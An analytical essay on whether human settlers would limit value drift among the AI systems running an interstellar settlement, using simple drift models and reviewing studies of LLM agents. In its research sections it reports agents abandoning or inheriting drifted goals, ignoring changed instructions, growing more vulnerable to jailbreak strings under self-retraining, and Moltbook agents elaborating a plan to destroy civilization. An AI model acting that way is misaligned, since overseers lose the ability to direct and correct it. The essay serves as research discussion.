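# Whether living humans act as a brake on value drift

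## Value drift and the case for a human presence

A settlement around another star would be a self-sustaining community too far from Earth for quick correction. One near Tau Ceti, a Sun-like star about twelve light years away, might have a few thousand people and AI systems that run its reactors, farms and factories, settle most disputes and choose most of what it builds. If the people asked Earth whether some new practice of the machines was acceptable, they would wait about twenty-four years for an answer. By then many of them would have retired, and the machines might have been replaced dozens of times.

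Value drift is a change in what a person, a society or an AI system aims at that the earlier self did not choose and would not endorse on reflection. Long communication delays make it harder to check. *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (2017) forecasts "extreme cultural drift" among settlements that cannot converse with Earth or with one another without delay, although their cultures would still inherit a good deal from their founders. That forecast concerns human settlers, and a settlement run mostly by AI adds a second population whose aims might drift.

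Some people expect the biological humans living in a settlement to keep its values from drifting. Others reply that human cultures change quickly on their own, so the presence of humans wouldn't prevent drift. The two sides can easily argue about different things, because the settlement could stay close to the values of the founders who sent or started it, or to those of the people now living there. Suppose the founders banned editing children's genes, but eight centuries later everyone in the settlement wants edited children and the machines provide them. The machines are then serving the current residents very well while no longer following the founders' values.

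### Considered change, selection and lock-in

Many changes in values are not drift. Someone who despises a group, then meets its members and drops the prejudice, has changed in a way their earlier self would probably accept after learning the facts. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, argues that human values are malleable and can change legitimately or illegitimately. On that view, an AI system goes wrong if it causes illegitimate change or prevents legitimate change. A settlement that froze every opinion its founders held would therefore have failed too.

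Founders who write a charter face a practical version of this problem, because later generations will know more than they do but may also want different things. *A model of value drift* weighs the gains from learning against the losses from drift. If knowledge only accumulates, then other things equal, a planner who cares about every generation prefers to delay a decision. This preference can reverse when the early generations disagree widely and the later ones converge, because an early binding decision may then be fairer to the early ones.

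The test of endorsement becomes ambiguous over long periods. *What's your p weird*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about a future with well-behaved superintelligent AI, describes a path on which most people at each point endorse the next step on reflection, but the people at the start would reject where it ends. The definition therefore needs to specify which point in time "the earlier self" refers to. If each generation in the settlement compares itself only with its parents, it may find no drift, while a comparison with the founders may show a great deal.

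Selection among competing groups can change a society's values even if no member's values change. Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964) gives an interstellar case, which Centauri Dreams' *Is Interstellar Flight Inevitable?* (2023) retells. A starship lands on a distant planet and its biological crew dies. The surviving machines run on solar power, which favors smaller machines because they need less of it, and over a long time they evolve into swarms of tiny mites. The story doesn't require any single machine's goals to have changed, only that some kinds of machine lasted and others did not. From the founders' point of view the result is as bad as drift, but the remedy differs. Error-checking would protect each machine's goals from random corruption, but it would not stop the machines whose goals lead them to make the most copies from outnumbering the rest.

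Lock-in is a state in which nobody can change a set of values any longer. EA Forum's *Value lock-in* applies the term to the values that determine the long-term future of life originating on Earth. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson defines it as the moment when "the values that control actions stop changing". The philosopher William MacAskill compares society to molten glass that can still take many shapes and may later set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) quotes this comparison and calls his claim that history shows "early plasticity, later rigidity" contentious. If the claim holds for settlements, the first decades after landing would matter far more than later ones.

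People disagree about whether lock-in would be bad. A reader of *What's your p weird* replied that new facts should change only a rational agent's instrumental values, the things it wants as a means to something else, and not what it wants for its own sake. On this view, an AI that really shared human values ought to lock them in at once. The essay treats freezing values as plainly foolish, because early twenty-first-century values have not caught up with early twenty-first-century conditions. The disagreement depends on whether the things people want for their own sake can improve. Someone who thinks they can't will see every such change as a loss and want values locked in as firmly as engineering allows, while someone who thinks they can will need a safeguard that permits some changes.

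### What moves values

On his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson lists seven influences on how values change. The examples below are mostly imaginary.

- Inertia: values change less when important, entrenched systems depend on them. If a settlement's law, housing and inheritance all assume lifelong marriage, marriage will change more slowly there than taste in music.
- Growth: civilization gains more total influence over nearly everything as time passes. A settlement that once managed a single valley and now manages a planet applies its values, whatever they are, to much more of the world.
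- Competition: values that consistently win important contests become more common. Habitats that prize large families outnumber, after some generations, the habitats that do not.
- Influence drift: chance moves power from some agents to others. A pressure failure kills half the families from one founding ship, and the outlook of the other ship's families prevails although nobody has changed their mind.
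- Internal drift: an individual's values change in complicated ways over a lifetime. A woman who devotes herself to charity at twenty-five may have lost interest at forty. *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift* treats this as a planning problem for people who want to do good: the more common such change is, the stronger the case for helping now over training to help later.
- Culture drift: people's values change together. In a contest of piety each household tries to be a little stricter than its neighbours, and the whole town ends up with rules that no household wanted.
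- Context: technology, wealth, even a stable sun affect how the other processes run. Feudal loyalties faded as societies became technological, and *What's your p weird* counts that sort of change as a useful response to new circumstances.

Hanson's "culture drift" covers more than cultural drift in the narrow sense, which is change in a society's shared norms that neither choice nor usefulness explains. The narrow sense includes the contest of piety but not the end of feudalism.

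A human presence would affect these influences unevenly. People might add inertia, for instance if the settlement's law requires a human jury for every change in the machines' instructions. They would also bring their own internal and cultural drift, and a community of a few thousand is small enough for chance to matter. If each member of a generation of 3,000 copies an outlook from a randomly chosen member of the last one, a view that half the people hold gains or loses about 0.9 percentage points per generation by chance. Among 3 million people, the figure is about 0.03 percentage points.

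Hanson thinks the historical record of value change looks like a random walk, in which each step takes a random direction, and he sees "no obvious limit to how far values can drift". He adds that many of the processes he lists speed up as society changes faster, and that most of the past acceleration came in a few jumps, with the arrival of culture, farming and industry. He expects machines that outcompete people at most jobs to be enough to cause another jump. A settlement founded after that would start in a period of fast change, so historical rates could badly understate how quickly its values would drift.

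### The argument in four premises

No full published defence of the claim seems to exist for the interstellar case. Public arguments for sending people to the stars usually rest on other grounds. Mindplex's *Should we still want biological space colonists (Part 2)?* (2025) reports replies from space and AI enthusiasts that ranged from an enthusiastic yes to an emphatic no. Its own case for human colonists is that people want people to explore space, that human missions inspire young scientists and engineers, and that most of the public is not yet ready to see AI as its descendants. Keeping the machines' values steady is not among its reasons. What follows is therefore a reconstruction:

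1. Without humans present, the values of the settlement's AI systems would drift.
2. The values of the people living there would move less, or would stay within bounds.
3. The presence of those people would affect what the settlement does.
4. Nothing cheaper would do the same job.

If all four hold, the founders have a reason to send living people, over and above any wish to see humans among the stars.

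The premise about machines concerns goal drift, an AI system's gradual departure from the goal its makers gave it. There is some evidence of this in present systems. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found many AI agents vulnerable to drift under pressure from the material they had to read while working. According to Hanson, AI systems that take on roles near people will express fairly human-like values for as long as people keep testing and adjusting them. If so, the main danger from AI values begins when that frequent oversight ends. Goal drift is different from optimization excess, which is pursuing a measurable target so hard that it destroys what the target stood for. A farm system told to maximise calories might grow nothing but sugar for a thousand years without any drift in its values. People who eat the food may still be useful in that case, but for a reason that has little to do with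 drift.

The closest source on the contrast between machines and people is *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). It argues that present AI systems have "acquired preferences" but no inherent values, because they do not produce their own components and natural selection has not shaped them to survive and reproduce. Instead, they have been selected to meet users' demands. A defender of the human presence could build on this, because humans have concerns that come from having a body, such as hunger, pain, illness, the care of children and death. These would persist in a settlement after the last user on Earth had stopped sending requests. But a theory of where values come from does not show how far they can drift. People with the same hunger and fear of death have lived under very different moralities, and Hanson sees no obvious limit to the range of values that humans can express. Scientific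 American's *An Evolutionary Biologist Imagines the Future Traits of Space Colonists* also points out that settlers' bodies and cultures will evolve.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a formal model related to the premise about influence. In the model, helpful AI behaviour can survive while AI systems depend on human support, but it declines after decoupling, the point at which humans stop deciding which systems get copied and kept running.

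Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, come closest to defending a human anchor outright. They argue that for AI systems that serve human purposes, people or institutions must keep the authority to set and revise the goal, even where machines do all the routine checking. Their examples, such as coding agents and medical sign-off, are set on Earth, with the responsible person within reach. They also allow for a lot of automation. Validated checks can run without a human, and a well-specified task may need almost no outside input while it runs. Their argument supports the fourth premise only in part, because it suggests that somebody must have authority over the goal but leaves open whether they have to live in the settlement. Hanson mentions a possible cheaper substitute, AI systems whose values are stored redundantly in small, modular parts and sealed off from changes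 elsewhere in the system. He expects such systems to suffer much less from internal and culture drift, but to remain exposed to influence drift and competition.

### Brake, anchor and reference

Supporters of a human presence may see it as a brake, an anchor or a reference. A brake slows value change without setting its direction. An anchor pulls values back towards a point when they move away from it, though that point may itself move. A reference lets people or machines measure drift, whether or not it can also correct it.

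A small model shows how much the difference matters. Let x be the position of the machines' values on a line, with the founders' values at zero, and measure time in centuries. With nothing to hold them, the machines follow a random walk:

dx = σ dW

Here dx is the change over a short time dt, dW is a random push with mean zero and variance dt, and σ is the step size. Because random pushes partly cancel, the spread (the standard deviation) after T centuries is σ√T, so σ is measured in distance per square-root century. If the unit of distance is the spread that one unattended century produces, then σ = 1, and the spread after 100 centuries is 10. Of a thousand such settlements, about two thirds would lie within 10 units of their founders' values after ten thousand years. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured σ for a society.

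A brake that halves the step to σ = 0.5 reduces the spread after 100 centuries from 10 to 5. The spread still grows without limit, and it reaches 10 after 400 centuries.

An anchor adds a pull of strength k towards a point a:

dx = −k(x − a) dt + σ dW

With k = 0.1, the pull closes roughly a tenth of the gap each century. If the anchor stays fixed at the founders' values, the spread is σ√((1 − e^(−2kT)) / 2k), which comes to √5, or about 2.2, and hardly grows after the first few dozen centuries.

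Living people are not a fixed point. Let the anchor make its own random walk, independent of the machines' walk, starting from the founders' values with step size s:

da = s dB

The variance of the machines' position, the square of the spread, then becomes

σ²(1 − e^(−2kT)) / 2k + s²(T − 2(1 − e^(−kT)) / k + (1 − e^(−2kT)) / 2k)

For k = 0.1 and T = 100, this reduces to 5σ² + 85s². If the humans wander at 0.3, the settlement ends up with a spread of √12.65, about 3.6. If they wander at 1, as fast as the unattended machines, the spread is √90, about 9.5. By contrast, the variance of the gap between the machines and the living humans levels off under an anchor. It is (σ² + s²)(1 − e^(−2kT)) / 2k.

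| Arrangement, after 100 centuries | Spread around founders' values | Spread around living humans' values |
|---|---|---|
| Machines unattended, humans wander at 1 | 10 | 14.1 |
| Brake halves the machines' step, humans wander at 1 | 5 | 11.2 |
| Anchor fixed at founders' values | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Anchor of humans who wander at 0.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Anchor of humans who wander at 1 | 9.5 | 3.2 |

A moving anchor keeps the settlement near its living humans but not near its founders. When the humans wander as fast as the machines (s = 1), the anchor cuts the machines' distance from the living humans from 14.1 to 3.2 but barely reduces their distance from the founders. The brake halves the distance from the founders but leaves the machines far from the living humans. Someone who wants the settlement to remain the founders' project should prefer the brake to a human anchor, unless the humans wander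 less than about half as fast as the machines (the break-even value of s is 0.49). When s is above about 1.06, the human anchor carries the settlement further from its founders than leaving the machines alone would.

The four premises therefore matter to different degrees for the two aims. Staying close to the living requires only that people have enough influence for the machines to follow them, even if human values change. Staying close to the founders depends heavily on the stability premise, and also on the premise about machine drift. If the machines would not have drifted (σ = 0), tying them to humans whose values drift at 0.3 raises the spread from 0 to 2.8, and tying them to humans whose values drift at 1 raises it to 9.2.

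Humans and machines can also influence each other. *What's your p weird* compares an AI that does whatever people want, while also shaping what they want, to a self-driving car that steers by a weather-vane on its own bonnet. If the humans in the model are pulled towards the machines' values as strongly as the machines are pulled towards theirs, the two groups' values wander together. People who would have ended with a spread of 3 around the founders' values now end with one of about 5.1, and the machines' spread rises from 3.6 to 5.5. (When both sides wander at 1, the mutual pull helps a little, because two independent walks partly average out, and the machines' spread falls from 9.5 to 7.2.) The machines' influence would be strongest where they raise the first settlers. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) discusses seed ships that would grow and raise humans at the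 destination, and supposes that the ships could imprint the infants with particular values, such as religious or libertarian ones. People raised this way could hardly serve as an independent check on the machines that raised them.

The random walk is an assumption. Real values vary along many dimensions, which multiplies all the distances in the table by a common factor if the dimensions behave alike. A more serious problem is that some change has a direction. Selection pushes steadily one way, and *What's your p weird* describes a trend over several centuries towards wider moral concern, more equality and less religion. A steady push of 0.1 per century moves an unattended settlement 10 units in 100 centuries, in addition to the random drift. A brake that halves the push reduces this to 5. A fixed anchor with pull 0.1 holds the displacement to about 1, so a real pull back towards the starting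 point helps even more against selection than against random drift. However, the same pull resists considered change. At a pull of 1, the random spread falls to 0.7, and the settlement is close to lock-in, with little room for improvements that the founders did not foresee.

A reference changes none of these numbers by itself. If the settlement can measure x exactly and does nothing about it, k remains zero and the spread is still 10. But deliberate correction requires knowing the gap, and a system may be unable to find that gap by examining only itself. Li and colleagues, who use the word "anchor" for the point where outside information or judgment enters a system, prove a simple version of this. If two possible histories leave the same internal record but the goal has drifted in only one of them, no monitor that reads only the record can be right about both, and adding more monitors of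 the same record does not help. They give the example of a bibliography, where an invented citation can look just like a real one and only a search of the published literature will tell them apart. People in the settlement could provide that outside comparison for their own current wishes, since the machines can ask them. Their testimony about the founders' wishes is weaker evidence after ten thousand years, because in the model, people who wander at 1 are themselves typically 10 units from where the founders stood.

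## Whether AI values drift when no humans are present

The random-walk model assumes that unattended machines drift. Real ones might drift in at least three ways. The controller of a settlement's farms could stray from its instructions during one long job, such as managing a ten-year drought, and return to them when the next job begins. If the settlement trains new controllers on records of what the old ones did, the new ones can learn the old ones' lapses. A habit could also spread among thousands of controllers that read one another's messages, even if nobody retrains them. Researchers have studied all three in language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, but only over short periods.

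### Drift within one task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each simulated quarter, the agent received new prices and could buy and sell stocks. Its instructions were either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held, and each choice of stock served one goal at the expense of the other. For 30 quarters the agent also received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal but never ordered it to switch. The drift score compares the agent's purchases with those it makes without this pressure. An agent that normally puts 80% of its available money into stocks that fit its goal, and 60% under pressure, scores 0.2 out of a maximum of 1.

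The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs for each condition. When the instructions only stated the goal, the profit-seeking agents ended with scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and the emission-cutting agents with scores between 0.25 and 0.37. More emphatic instructions, which described it as the agent's only goal, removed nearly all the drift.

The two highest scores, both above 0.9, came from the more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so forgetfulness is probably not the explanation. Messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train into these models. An agent that gave up profit to reduce emissions may therefore have been acting on trained values that were more stable than the instruction. Arike and colleagues studied only goals given to an agent in its instructions, but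 founders would also worry about its trained values.

In another test, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then go back to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal almost perfectly after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Across the models, failing to sell the old, profitable stocks was a bigger problem than buying the wrong new ones.

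The length of the record doesn't seem to explain this. Most scores fell sharply when the researchers replaced the temporary phase with equally long filler. When they instead filled the record with examples of the agent giving meaningless answers, drift rose with the number of examples. They concluded that agents tend to copy the pattern of their past behavior, but called the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

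*Inherited Goal Drift* repeated the fund simulation with newer models. GPT-4o mini drifted again under 30 quarters of pressure, while GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the other recent models showed almost no drift. The newer models were less reliable when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction and generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered reliably. In a harder version, the newer models inherited a failed change of goal after a temporary phase of 32 quarters, and only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks.

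These results are evidence against a simple version of the premise about machine drift, because recent agents with clear instructions mostly followed them. The results also show how a lapse could last. A settlement's machines would constantly take over unfinished work from older machines, and some models treat the record of that work as a guide to what to do next.

The inherited drift was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where most models returned to their assigned goal of treating insured patients before uninsured ones, however ill they were. An agent that treated the sickest first would have counted as drifting. The score measures obedience to an instruction, so an agent can score well by following a bad one. Agents can also be too stable to follow a deliberate change of plan from their founders. In another test, the researchers changed the instructions halfway through, from profit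 to emissions, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently went on maximising profit.

Asking AI agents about their goals would help only up to a point. In experiments by Arike and colleagues, the agents' statements about their goals matched their conduct fairly well. But AIhub's *The Malleable Mind* (2026) reports that a model's beliefs can shift simply because a conversation grows longer, without hostile pressure, and warns that an agent may deny a change that is evident in its choices.

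### Whether drift settles at a level

If something pulled models back towards their goal, their drift would level off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) report such levelling off in *Drift No More?*. In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for an increasingly conversational style. In another, it played a customer with a fixed aim, such as exchanging a keyboard. At each turn, the researchers measured how far the model's probabilities for the next words diverged from those of GPT-4.1, their standard for goal-consistent behaviour. The divergence stayed within a band over roughly eight to ten turns. Reminders of the goal lowered the average divergence by 6 to 12% in the customer task.

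To test for a pull, they fitted the change in the divergence D from one turn to the next:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b·D(t) + noise

If b is negative, high values of D tend to fall, and D should settle around −a/b. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, that level was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, it was slightly higher with reminders, at 15.7 compared with 14.8 without.

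A negative b is weak evidence of an anchor. If D behaved like the position x in the anchor model, b would equal −(1 − e^(−k)), where k is the pull per turn, and would lie between −1 and 0. A pull of 0.1 gives a b of about −0.1. At −1, each turn's value is independent of the one before. Five of the six slopes that Dongre and colleagues report are below −1, and one is −2.44, which, if taken literally, means the swings would grow with every turn. An eight-turn run also has only seven changes, so even a random walk will often seem to return to its average. Noise around a fairly constant level would explain the results about as well as a pull would. Dongre and colleagues distinguish this loss of context from a change in a model's values.

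A real pull could also take AI values somewhere the founders never intended. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven language models debate 20 controversial topics, either with copies of themselves or with one another. Conversations between copies moved towards stable end regions that depended more on the model than on the topic. Conversations between different models usually ended between the two models' regions.

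The anchor model represents this as a pull towards the machines' own resting point. Suppose this point is 5 units from the founders' values, with σ = 1 and a pull of 0.1 per century. After 100 centuries the machines' values would be about 5 units from the founders', with a spread of 2.2. Someone who checked only whether the machines' values had stopped moving would miss this difference. In a mixed population, the resting point would also depend on which AI models had the most copies.

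### Retraining on a system's own output

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim about machines without people, arguing that no society of AI agents can keep improving itself, remain completely isolated and stay reliably safe all at once. If this is right, the founders of such a society must give up one of the three, and a human presence would be one way to end the isolation.

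Their argument begins with an ideal distribution of outputs, π*, which gives every possible text the probability it should have by human standards. Nearly all of that probability falls on a set of safe texts. The society's actual output in round t has a distribution P_t, and the gap between the two is

D(π* ‖ P_t) = Σ π*(z) log(π*(z) / P_t(z))

where the sum runs over all texts z. The gap is zero when the two distributions match. It becomes large when the society hardly ever produces texts that are common in the ideal.

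In each round the society draws N texts from its own output, which it may first filter by its own criteria, and every agent retrains to make those texts as likely as possible. Let Θ_t be the state of all the agents together. Isolation means that, given Θ_t, the next state does not depend any further on human standards. A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, then gives

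I(π*; Θ_{t+1}) ≤ I(π*; Θ_t)

Here I is mutual information, which is how much an observer could learn about human standards by examining the agents. A scribe who has only a smudged copy of a recipe is in the same position, because nothing in the copy can restore the missing words.

The loss comes from sampling. If a kind of output has probability p, the chance that it is missing from all N samples is (1 − p)^N. For example, if one output in a thousand is a refusal to help with some rare but dangerous request, a round of 1,000 samples has a 37% chance of containing no such refusal. Wang and colleagues assume that when a kind of output and everything similar to it are missing from a round, its expected probability falls by at least a fixed proportion, apart from a small error term. This makes it more likely to be missing from the next round too. Over many rounds, unsafe outputs may replace the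 lost ones, or the agents may be left with a narrower range of safe outputs. The gap D grows in both cases.

AI values could drift when no humans are present, though the theory does not show that they must. In the simplest version of the theory, each retrained agent reproduces the exact proportions in its sample, so an output that falls to zero never returns, just as a small community can lose a minority opinion by chance.

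The inequality prevents information about human standards from growing in isolation, but it allows the two sides to be equal, so the information need not shrink. If the machines keep one unaltered copy of the founders' original system as part of their state, then Θ_t always contains Θ_0, and the information stays at its starting value for as long as the copy survives, even if the other machines go on learning. This does not guarantee that they will consult the copy or behave well. For example, machines that always did the exact opposite of what the founders wanted would still have complete information about the founders' wishes.

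The proof also has a technical problem. Wang and colleagues define π* as a single fixed distribution, and the mutual information between anything and a fixed quantity is zero. The inequality is therefore trivial unless one treats human standards as uncertain, with π* as one possibility among many. That repair is easy, but the proof would still only cover what an observer could learn, which falls short of showing how machines behave.

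Wang and colleagues' result about the growing gap requires two conditions besides isolation. A kind of safe output that matters by human standards must already be so rare that samples often miss it, and the assumption about missing outputs must hold. Larger samples make the first condition harder to meet. With 10,000 samples instead of 1,000, the chance of missing the one-in-a-thousand refusal drops from 37% to about 1 in 22,000. The agents could also use their own filter to favour rare refusals. Wang and colleagues write in their corollary only that isolated systems "typically" degrade, although in their abstract they call a safe isolated system impossible. D can also rise without harm, for instance if the agents lose half of their polite ways of declining a request.

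The inequality also applies to people. Without messages from Earth, the settlers' information about the founders' values cannot increase either, so people have a built-in advantage only if π* stands for the values of those now alive.

### The experiment with Qwen3-8B

To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues built small societies of agents from Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, and let them improve themselves for 20 rounds. One version used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards. A questioner agent set problems for a solver agent. The solver learned from them, and the solver's performance then helped train the questioner. In the other version, the agents discussed topics and stored summaries for later use.

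The researchers tested the agents' resistance to misuse with 50 harmful requests, adding strings of characters designed to break the model's refusals. They rated the replies from 1 (no harm) to 5. They also asked 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses true answers over common falsehoods.

Under reinforcement learning, harmfulness rose from 3.6 to 4.1, the attacks succeeded increasingly often, and truthfulness fell. With stored summaries, harmfulness rose less but truthfulness fell more steeply. Wang and colleagues suggest that the summaries passed on and reinforced the agents' factual mistakes.

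The agents' starting score of 3.6 out of 5 means that the attack often worked before the society had changed much. Over the 20 rounds, the agents became less resistant to deliberate attack. That may matter a great deal in a settlement with hostile factions, but it isn't a direct measure of what the agents aim at when nobody attacks them.

A more serious weakness is that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group of agents that went through the same 20 rounds with human input, so the experiment cannot show that isolation caused the decline. Retraining itself is a plausible cause. Qi and colleagues, whose 2023 paper supplied the harm scale, state in its title that fine-tuning aligned models compromises their safety "even when users do not intend to". The same decline might have occurred if a person had supplied all the questions. Wang and colleagues propose human reviewers, automatic rule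 checks and comparisons with the original model as remedies, but do not report trying any.

The experiment also departs from the theory it is meant to support, which is about agents that learn to reproduce samples of their own output. Reinforcement learning favours whatever earns a reward, so a fall in safety could come from a badly chosen reward, which is closer to over-optimization than to random loss. Wang and colleagues describe the agents with stored summaries as changing mainly by accumulating notes. Both versions got worse, which is a good reason not to take safety for granted, but neither isolates the mechanism in the proof.

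### Moltbook and populations of agents

Wang and colleagues take evidence from a larger society, Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened on January 28, 2026. They describe it as a closed system without human feedback. In one of their cases, an agent announced a mock religion called Crustafarianism, and others joined it and wrote doctrine instead of objecting. In another, an account named WinWard called for AI autonomy and drew applause. Some agents treated a plan for destroying human civilization as a hypothetical exercise and added details to it.

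Humans were involved in Moltbook from the start. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), the people who set up the agents wrote files specifying the agents' beliefs, personalities and posting habits. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers traced the platform's claimed 1.5 million agents to roughly 17,000 human accounts. Journalists also found that an exposed database let people post directly as any agent.

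Li tried to estimate how much of the activity was autonomous. The software behind the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so steady posting suggests an agent acting alone and erratic posting suggests a person prompting it. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. The account that first posted about Crustafarianism posted erratically. WinWard was one of four accounts that together wrote about a third of all comments, almost all on a single day, and Li attributes these accounts to a bot farm.

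The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, since a faulty server can also make an agent post erratically. Li's main check on the method is a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent needed new login credentials. Erratic accounts made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours after the restart, which fits the idea that people had to log them back in. But Li also writes that the regular agents needed no reconfiguration and returned before the human operators did, which contradicts that description of the restart. Even so, Wang and colleagues' argument depends on Moltbook having been isolated, and the human-written files alone show that it was not.

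Other studies suggest that interaction among the agents explains little of their behaviour. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that strict rules in the agents' instructions changed their behaviour overnight, while a flattering tone and a uniform vocabulary persisted whatever the instructions said. It attributes the changes to the instructions and the persistent traits to the underlying models. It also found that the agents hardly ever argued. In Li's data, 93.8% of comments were direct replies to a post, and agents returned a comment in only about 1 case in 100. Cultural drift requires members to respond to one another over time, which rarely happened on Moltbook.

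A comparison with people in the same setting would also help, since people on forums invent joke religions and cheer on rousing slogans too. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) examined 15 days of posts but did not verify that the accounts were non-human, and it names the lack of a human comparison as its most important gap. The controlled debates by Ko and Geiping are better evidence of how populations of machines settle, although they involved only two speakers at a time.

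### From short runs to centuries

None of these experiments gives a value of σ for a settlement. The 64 quarters in the fund simulation cover sixteen years, but the agent went through them in about as much text as a short novel. Twenty rounds of retraining might span twenty days or twenty generations of machines, depending on how often a settlement retrains them.

Success in a short test is also weak evidence about rare failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a drift score of zero for its purchases in all 240 runs with a temporary goal. If the runs are independent, that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 1.2% per run. At that rate, a machine that did one such job a day could fail four or five times a year. Over ten thousand years, it would do about 3.65 million jobs. To show with the same confidence that the expected number of failures over that period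 is below one, testers would need roughly 11 million runs without a failure.

However, those failures need not add up. If every job starts from the original model and instructions, each lapse ends with the job, so the lapses don't accumulate into a random walk. Values can drift over centuries only if something carries the lapses forward, such as an inherited record, stored memories or retraining on past output. The premise about machine drift is therefore much more plausible for machines that learn from their predecessors than for machines that restart from a fixed original. A settlement may find it hard to do without machines that learn from their predecessors, because its circumstances will change in ways the founders could not build into the original system.

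Small models from 2024 and 2025 are a poor guide to how fast such learning machines would drift. The newer models in the fund simulation resisted pressure that moved GPT-4o mini, so drift rates from weak models may be too high. But a more capable system may have more freedom to change its own training, which none of these experiments allowed on a large scale. The experiments can show ways drift might occur and disprove claims that it always or never does.

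A more informative experiment would start several identical societies of agents and retrain them all by the same amount. One would learn only from its own output. Each of the others would also receive either judgments from living people, a fixed library of human writing, or regular comparisons with an untouched copy of the original model. If all the societies deteriorated equally, retraining would be the likely cause and isolation would matter little. If only the isolated society deteriorated, the agents would need some outside reference, but not necessarily a living one. The result would support sending people only if the society with human judges did clearly better than those with the library or the original copy.

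## How fast human values change on their own

People in a settlement could limit drift in its machines' values only if their own values stayed fairly stable. Having human bodies may keep some of people's concerns the same, but culture also shapes what they want, and culture can change within a lifetime. The premise that human values are stable therefore depends partly on how fast cultures change when nobody steers them.

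### Hanson's reply

Hanson thinks people who worry about drift in AI values are worrying about the wrong thing. He argues that human culture is malleable and that history is a random walk that speeds up as society changes faster. He concludes that people who care less about others' values the more those values differ from their own should expect to dislike the distant future, even if nobody ever builds AI. AI may speed up the change, but Hanson says the real concern would then be the speed.

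He offers no solution. Stopping drift might require something like a world government, which he considers too hard and too dangerous to attempt for now.

Hanson's argument is weaker for a distant settlement than for Earth. He grants that AI systems could in principle hold any values, a wider range than people can. He expects that working near people will keep their values fairly human-like. But in a settlement with a few thousand people and perhaps millions of machines, most machines would deal mainly with other machines. Human and machine values might then drift at similar speeds but over very different ranges.

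History also gives only weak evidence that drift has no limit. In the earlier model, unattended values spread by 1 unit in the first century and by about 7.1 units over 50 centuries, roughly the length of recorded history. A weak pull back towards the starting point, of 0.01 per century, would reduce that to 5.6. A single history is not enough to tell the two cases apart. After 1,000 centuries, however, the spread would be 31.6 units without the pull and 7.1 with it. A steady trend could also go unnoticed, because over 50 centuries any trend below about 0.28 units per century moves values by less than two standard deviations of the random spread.

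Even so, Hanson's reply doesn't require human values to drift without limit. If they change only about as fast as the machines' values, people would already do a poor job of preserving the founders' values.

### Cultural drift and digital minds

In later writing Hanson argues that modern cultures have become worse at correcting themselves. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay written after an interview with him, quotes his case at length. He says culture evolves by natural selection. Customs improve when many different cultures exist and the badly adapted ones die out, as long as neither the environment nor the cultures change too fast for this selection to work.

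Hanson thinks all of these conditions have got worse. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones, and then largely into a single elite world culture. Cultures hardly ever die now, because of wealth, health and peace. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and the most admired people are often activists who change norms for reasons unrelated to survival. He exempts technology and business, where individuals can easily try something new and others can copy it. He worries about norms that one person can't easily change, such as when people marry and how many children they are expected to have. He reads falling birth rates as a sign of the damage, and predicts that a shrinking population will nearly stop innovation. Insular groups with large families, such as the Amish, would then gradually replace the present culture.

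The essay questions the link between population and innovation. Hanson relies on a model by the economist Charles Jones, who says its results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, think universities and research institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. Hanson answers that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a post on LessWrong, asks from whose point of view the drift is a problem. It argues that if the Amish replace a liberal culture that has too few children, selection between cultures is working as it should. Hanson replied that people value parts of their culture that would be lost if another replaced it, and that Romans who liked Roman culture had reason to resist the change to Christian culture. The poster answered that this is still a view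 from inside the culture. Another reader doubted that the Amish would stay the same as they grew, and suggested that liberal groups might split off from them and become the majority.

The disagreement matters here because Hanson uses "drift" to mean movement away from customs that help a culture survive, while the founders of a settlement would use it to mean movement away from their own values. A well-adapted culture may be far from those values. If the founders wanted small families and plenty of leisure, selection among habitats could replace both within a few centuries. That would solve Hanson's problem, but the founders' values would be lost.

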